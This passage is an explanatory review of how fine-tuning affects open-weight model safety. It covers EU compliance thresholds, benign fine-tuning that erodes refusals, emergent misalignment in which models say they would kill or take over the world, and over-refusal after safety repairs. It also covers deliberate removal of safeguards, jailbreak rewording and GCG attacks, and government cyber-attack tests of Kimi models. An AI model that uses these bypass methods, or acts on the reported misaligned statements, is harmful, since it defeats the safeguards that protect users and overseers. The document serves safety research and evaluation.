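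Thomson is a harder case because its developers did not train the original and may not know how much compute it took. Using the Commission's hardware-based method, Chen and colleagues estimate that their own training took 4.6 × 10^23 operations. That would be less than a third of the original model's training compute if Qwen3.5-397B took more than about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training on roughly 13.5 trillion tokens with 17 billion active parameters.

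If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. It is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. Thomson's total is well below the higher threshold and about fourteen times the lower one.

The counting method also matters, because the two estimates given earlier for Thomson's continued pretraining, 2.5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 operations, fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold. A company near a threshold should therefore record which method it used and why.

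### Duties that don't depend on compute

A company can also become a model's provider without training it. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product there as the provider. A company planning to sell an adapted model in the EU should therefore check for such an exclusion before choosing a starting checkpoint.

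The Act also has separate rules for finished AI systems, which depend on what the system is for. Mayer Brown gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Commission's draft guidance treats as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. A company that fine-tunes a small model to rank applicants could be thousands of times below the one-third threshold and still have to meet the high-risk rules when they take effect on December 2, 2027.

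## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety tuning

An adapted model starts with the original model's safety tuning, but further training often weakens it even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, made up of everyday requests and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Both models became more harmful, though less so than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suspected that the models were forgetting their safety tuning, or that training for helpfulness worked against it.

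Filtering the data doesn't solve this. Toxicity filters detect harmful content, so they don't remove harmless examples, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

### How much safety models lose

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two finished models on Alpaca examples and measured the percentage of harmful requests each then fulfilled. The last column gives MMLU scores at the same three points.

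| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning damaged the whole Llama model, so the result in the first row is less alarming than it looks. The model's MMLU score fell 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team made five passes through the data at 2.5 times the learning rate it used for its own safety training. A developer who tested the resulting model would probably discard it. The Qwen result is more worrying because that model lost less than 5 points on MMLU while its compliance with harmful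 requests rose from 7% to 64%. A developer who checked only its general ability could easily miss the change.

Extra safety tuning beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues first trained both models on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced compliance to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen.

Published fine-tunes show smaller losses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared four finished models with 20 public models from the same families. On a 100-point safety scale, the eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points below the finished model. Excluding the base model, which never had the safety tuning, the average loss was 3.1 points. Relatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 points, while those of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B were slightly safer than the originals. General ability fell by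 8 to 14 points in every family. These results don't isolate accidental damage, because the sample includes models whose makers removed refusals on purpose. The finished Llama also scored only 55.8 for safety.

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on AILuminate, a set of harmful prompts. The base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the prompts. The Instruct version's unsafe rate was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning but 9.8% at the end of post-training, so Ai2's later training stages undid some of the earlier gain. The reasoning version finished at 15.3%, but its training data was also different, so reasoning may not be the cause of the higher rate. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and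 off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

### A few directions, or the first few words

One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Subtracting a model's average internal activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting this direction from the weights makes a model comply with harmful requests. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs it.

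If it does, the signal along that direction should be weaker in fine-tuned models. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found it about a quarter weaker in a medical version of Llama 2. Han and Takahashi measured how far the direction had turned in each of 20 public models and found only a weak link with how much the model had deteriorated. But their measure of deterioration included general knowledge, so this is a weak test of a claim about refusal.

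Another explanation is that safety tuning mostly teaches a model how to begin a response. A response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing will probably continue with help. Nearly all of Alpaca's answers start by helping. If this explanation is right, forcing the old opening should bring refusals back. Guo and colleagues tested this by making damaged Llama models start with words such as "I'm sorry". Compliance with harmful requests fell from 60% to 2% in the model with the most safety tuning and from 86% to 35% in one with less. The opening clearly matters, but forcing it didn't fully restore refusals in the second model. The test also can't show that much of the safety tuning survived, since an apology usually precedes a refusal in ordinary text and a model might continue that way without any safety tuning.

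### Harmless updates that bend towards sensitive directions

Neither account explains why training on harmless data should change the few weight directions that affect safety. If d of a model's n weight directions affect safety, a random update has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 such directions and 3 billion parameters, that is one part in 3 million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an answer. (This is a different Springer from the author of the overtraining study.) After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

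Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose g has no component in the sensitive directions. The first term then does no harm, but the second can still point into them, because H can turn the gradient. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient had pointed the wrong way from the start. The theory therefore predicts that safety will look stable and then fail quickly, and that steering only the first updates away from sensitive directions won't protect it.

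The experiments test only part of this. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the directions that matter most for safe responses. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for bad medical and financial advice than for school maths or conversation summaries, and training on the bad advice also did more harm. The overlap score failed on one subset of Alpaca and did not track harm under LoRA. They did not measure the H term or the growth with t⁴, because doing so takes too much computation. The results support the idea of sensitive directions but do not show whether curvature pulls training into them.

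The paper calls the damage inevitable when its conditions hold, but it is unclear how often they do. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42. Training Llama on the same problems with LoRA barely changed its score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10.

### Broken routing

In September 2026 Guo and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer leads to a refusal. They call the step from detection to refusal "routing" and place it in the last layers. After fine-tuning, refusals became much more sensitive to small weight changes in those layers. In the final layer, this sensitivity, called sharpness, rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions.

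The damaged model still contains the traces we would expect if its recognition of harm survived fine-tuning. The signal for refusing still rises through the later layers, but the signal for complying rises earlier and ends higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

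To show that the last layers are responsible, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one as it began its answer. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But after the final layer, a model only rescales the result and converts it into token probabilities, so copying that layer's output copies nearly the whole decision, wherever the fault arose. Chhabra and colleagues traced the weaker refusal signal in the medical Llama 2 to layers before the 13th. That model was trained on far more than 100 examples, so both findings may be right, but the location of the fault is not settled.

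If this account is right, repair should also be easy. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after training on 5,000. But Guo and colleagues did not report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, and a few refusals could teach a model to refuse everything. MMLU scores stayed about the same, but a model that refused every user could still do well on tests like MMLU, because they usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

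### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers even when the user, unlike in the cases so far, hasn't asked for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on responses containing insecure code that did not disclose the security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. A developer could cause this by accident, because real codebases contain plenty of insecure code.

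*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured emergent misalignment separately from any general effect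 of training on code.

GPT-4o showed a gap of 2.4 points. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both training runs. Three others showed one in only one of their two runs, and seven showed no significant gap in either.

The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout each 40-step run and looked for the last one without a significant gap. In the seven affected runs, the model at that checkpoint had on average 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code, and in five of them it had at least 90%. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints OpenAI doesn't release, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the gap and kept 98% of the skill. "Overtraining" in the paper's title means continuing to train after the task is nearly learned, not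 long pretraining.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is, because it depends so much on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned by the same test, and stopping training early never both prevented this and kept 90% of the skill. Some of that misalignment is just the trained behaviour, since the test includes questions about people's safety. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on unrelated questions, which is harder to explain that way. Nutter and colleagues also got misaligned answers from Qwen3-14B after training it on bad medical advice, so a model doesn't have to be huge to have this problem.

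The effect of model size is also uncertain. Fine-tuning on code caused worse misalignment in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), but that result depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Dickson and colleagues found a weak opposite trend among models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning lost more alignment, which suggests that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety tuning. Other researchers think the model adopts a different persona.

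Stopping early may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Also, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

### Preventing the damage

The simplest precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama in which this made the models safer but also made them refuse too many harmless requests. Anyone who tries it should therefore also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

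Choosing the harmless examples carefully gives some protection. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and one Llama model's compliance was 54% instead of 83%. With a different selection method, another Llama model did slightly worse than with random examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that safety tuning lasts longer when its data is less similar to the fine-tuning data, but few people adapting a model can see the original safety data.

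Limiting how far the weights move protects safety tuning well in some experiments. In the table above, LoRA prevented almost all the damage from 100 examples, but for Llama it prevented much less of the damage from 5,000. A variant of sharpness-aware minimisation reduced Qwen's compliance after 100 examples from 64% to 33%, but Llama's only from 75% to 63%. LoRA doesn't always help, however. When Springer and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school maths, it did slightly more harm than full fine-tuning. Neither team measured over-refusal.

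Stopping training early helps more against emergent misalignment than against the loss of refusals, which can happen almost at once. The full fine-tuning runs on 100 examples lasted only 25 steps, and Springer and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies, scored each one on refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones, and moved the weights towards the better copies:

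θ_{t+1} = θ_t + αĝ_t − αλ(θ_t − θ_start)

Here ĝ_t is the update direction derived from the scores and α is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back towards the model as it was before the repair, with strength λ. The repair used only 30 prompts and lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the score on a maths test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or one problem in 200. Without the last term, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8% and the maths score fell to 91.5%. The reward discouraged needless refusals, but Latif and colleagues did not test for them afterwards. The same Claude model graded both the training and the main test.

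SPECTRA, which Chhabra and colleagues published in November 2026, needs no training. It takes the refusal direction r from the original finished model and edits a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned one:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. A layer that used to output h now outputs h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The value of rᵀΠh should be large on a harmful prompt, pushing the model towards refusing, and close to zero on a harmless one.

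The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit. GCG is an attack that searches for text to add to a prompt until the model complies.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG attack | Harmful requests in its own field | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
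| Gemma 2, medical | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

Domain knowledge barely changed. The largest loss on a general test was 5 points, for the Gemma finance model, which also had the largest gain in safety. Chhabra and colleagues measured over-refusal with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts, but a model that answers all of those may still refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer process. They also adjusted the strength of the edit for each model, and the models are old.

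Safety Direction Adapter, from the same month, is meant to be reusable. Han and Takahashi extract a direction v once from a finished model and add λv(vᵀW) to the matrices of any model fine-tuned from it. The edit has no Π to limit it to harmful prompts. They tested it on their 20 public models and got these average scores before and after the edit (higher is better in every column):

| Family | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
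|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The trade-off was worst for the largest models, which gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on accepting harmless requests. Many businesses would consider that a bad exchange. On the small Llama models, an older method called RESTA, which adds a whole set of weight differences instead of one direction, improved safety less (by 5.9 points) but made the models slightly more likely to accept harmless requests.

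Even these gains are uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. For the small models, relying on a single judge could turn the safety gain into a loss.

### What to test before and after

Developers should match their before-and-after tests to the product's reasoning mode and sampling settings as well as its system prompt.

A model that refuses everything has a high refusal rate, so safety tests also need harmless prompts, including ones that look dangerous. One public version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained to call software functions, scored 18 points higher than the original on safety but 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests.

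A model can also look safer than it is if missing answers are counted as safe. VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 64% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%. Users of an open reasoning model can usually read its reasoning too, which may contain harmful instructions even if the model refuses in its final answer.

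Safety tests that use only plainly worded requests miss many failures. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13% of one set of harmful requests as originally written and 92% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 ways. Thomson Reuters saw a similar pattern with Snowdon, whose refusal rate hardly changed while its adversarial pass rate fell by 17 points.

Testing for emergent misalignment requires both open-ended questions on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data and a separate test of truthfulness. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, only five of the 15 affected runs failed both tests. Developers should save checkpoints during training and test several of them, since the best one may not be the last.

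Detecting small differences between models requires repeated sampling. Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice, with the same recorded settings and one answer per prompt, and the models ranked differently each time. They then switched to eight answers per prompt.

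## Deliberate removal of safety tuning, and attempts to prevent it

The repairs described above help developers who want a safe model. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can use the same access to the weights to train the model out of refusing. A released base model has little safety tuning to remove.

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI has no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and every copy would keep working if OpenAI withdrew it. A developer can publish safety filters alongside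 the weights, but users can leave them switched off.

According to the same review, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many of these people may only want darker fiction or franker medical answers. The clearest harm so far comes from modified open-weight image models, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

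### Refusals and abilities

Removing a model's refusals exposes its existing capabilities but adds no new ones. A model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject will give poor answers once it stops refusing, so a high rate of compliance with harmful requests doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing safety tuning, for the same reasons that adding any ability is hard. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at the task at least occasionally, and new facts have to come from outside the model. An attacker's progress therefore depends heavily on what the model already knows.

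S(m, C) is the score of model m on a target task after training with budget C, and that task can be harmful. Broad knowledge and skill with tools raise the score either way, so a better starting point for a biotechnology company may also be better for someone with bad intentions. This complicates the decision for anyone choosing or releasing a starting checkpoint. Useful and harmful skills overlap little in Tajik or contract law but a lot in computer security, where finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

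### Estimating the worst case before release

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. A worst-case assessment instead estimates what the model could do after an attacker has changed it:

R(m, C) = max S_harm(a(m))

Here S_harm is the score on a dangerous task, and the maximum is taken over every change a that an attacker could make to model m with budget C. Nobody can try every change, so a real test gives only a lower bound on R.

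OpenAI carried out such an assessment before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

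Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the worst-case versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They concluded that gpt-oss was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. They also concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach High, and the company released it.

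OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers accept that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their second conclusion is more reliable than the first because they did not look for the worst case in the rival open models. Those models may be more capable than the comparison suggests, which would make the addition from gpt-oss even smaller.

Few other developers seem to have done the same. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release, though some may have run one without publishing it.

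### Government tests of 2026 models

Government institutes have begun testing these models themselves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together and published their findings on July 23.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, reached step 11, and the best American closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a real company should be harder to attack.

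Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The institutes report no attempt to make the model more capable through further training, so their results may understate the worst case. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In December, the institute found that the gap had broadly held, while openly available models had become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest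 network. Moonshot had already published the weights in November, before this result could affect the release.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and needed no modification. Each successful attack cost about $42. The main limit on misuse was therefore the model's capability, and a defence that only prevents the removal of refusals would achieve very little for models like this one.

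### Training a model to resist later changes

One kind of defence tries to make safety tuning hard to undo. During training, a program simulates an attack on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, it minimises

L = E_a[L_harm(a(θ))] + λL_keep(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and a is a simulated attack. L_harm is high if the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, and E_a averages it over the attacks. L_keep penalises the loss of ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much that counts. A related defence arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers also ruins the model's general ability, which leaves the attacker with a useless model.

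This defence is limited because the model learns to resist only the attacks its designers thought of and similar ones. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that one defence of each type failed under simple tests because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

Designers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test them, the best defences last for several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a defence that withstands thousands of steps may add only minutes and tens of dollars to an attacker's work. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing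 them burdensome.

These defences could also hinder honest developers. A company that trains a model to recognise toxic chemicals needs data similar to what the defence is meant to block. If the defence also interferes with training on this data, the model may learn the task badly or get worse at everything else. Developers who release a protected model should test it with legitimate fine-tuning in related fields as well as with attacks.

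### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The other approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that might teach something relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

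The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand. The protection from filtering also survived fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid the post-training defences. This second result may be more useful to people adapting models, because it means they are unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

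The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do a little of this training could afford to do more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover fairly harmless material. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, and it is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

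The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but the filters removed a lot of harmless text. The list of terms flagged 9.4% of the documents in the last stage of training, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, leaving 5.0% to be removed. A filtered model might therefore lack some of the ordinary biology that a vaccine company needs, and standard benchmarks could miss this. Restoring that knowledge would be as hard for the company as for an attacker.

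A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding a post-training defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from a model that reads it. But experts search better than novices, and models that know a field may likewise search it better than models that don't. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model ignorant of a field is also worse at research in it.

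It is also uncertain how well the result applies to commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues still found that the model's biology scores were about what would be expected from its general ability. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on its details, which developers rarely publish.

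Filtering doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. It may even need some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it. Computer security is probably the hardest case, since removing what attackers need would also remove much of what defenders need. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biology than for computer security, where governments have recorded the fastest recent progress.

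### The disagreement over added risk

People who favour releasing weights usually argue in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what already exists:

added risk = R(new model) − R(best alternative)

An attacker's alternatives include published information, closed models and the open models already in circulation, all of which carry some risk. The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If closed models' safeguards fail this often, a somewhat weaker open model may add little to what an attacker can already do. The spread of Chinese models also weakens the case for restraint by any one American company, because an attacker can use those models instead. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees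 their growing popularity as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers can do little.

Open-weight models also have considerable benefits, many of which AISI lists in the same article that warns about misuse. Organisations can run a model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. The developer can't change or withdraw a model that a customer depends on. Researchers can examine the weights, and AISI does some of its own safety research this way. Amazon (2026) cites customers' control over their hardware and data as one reason for publishing Ergo's weights.

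Open models also put pressure on prices, and the savings are as useful to attackers as to anyone else. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI puts the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

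Those who want more caution stress that a release is permanent and that nobody can monitor private copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition of the main international assessment, draws on more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The possible harm is also severe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-aided cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

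Taken alone, the success rate with ten attempts makes closed models look more like open ones than they are. The developer of a closed model may notice an account that repeatedly tries to get past its safeguards, and can block the account and fix the weakness. With an open model, the attacker can practise in private, and a method that works once will keep working.

Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to successive releases. Suppose each developer will publish a model if it scores at most 3 points above the best open model on some dangerous task. Five releases can then raise the best score from 40 to 55 while each passes the test. A fixed ceiling of 50 would have stopped the fourth. Wallace and colleagues also warn about such a series of small steps and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their argument for releasing gpt-oss was reasonable in 2025, but another developer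 can't simply reuse it for a much stronger model.

Some proposals fall between releasing everything and releasing nothing. CFG's *Beyond the binary* rejects the idea that these are the only two options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use export controls, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later.

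Moonshot planned a short staged release for Kimi K3, with eleven days between the online launch and the date set for releasing the weights. That was enough time for a preliminary test of one kind of ability. A worst-case assessment would take longer, and honest users would have to wait for the weights. For a model near the frontier in biology or computer security, a delay of a few weeks seems justified, provided that the developer is willing to change its plans if the results are bad.
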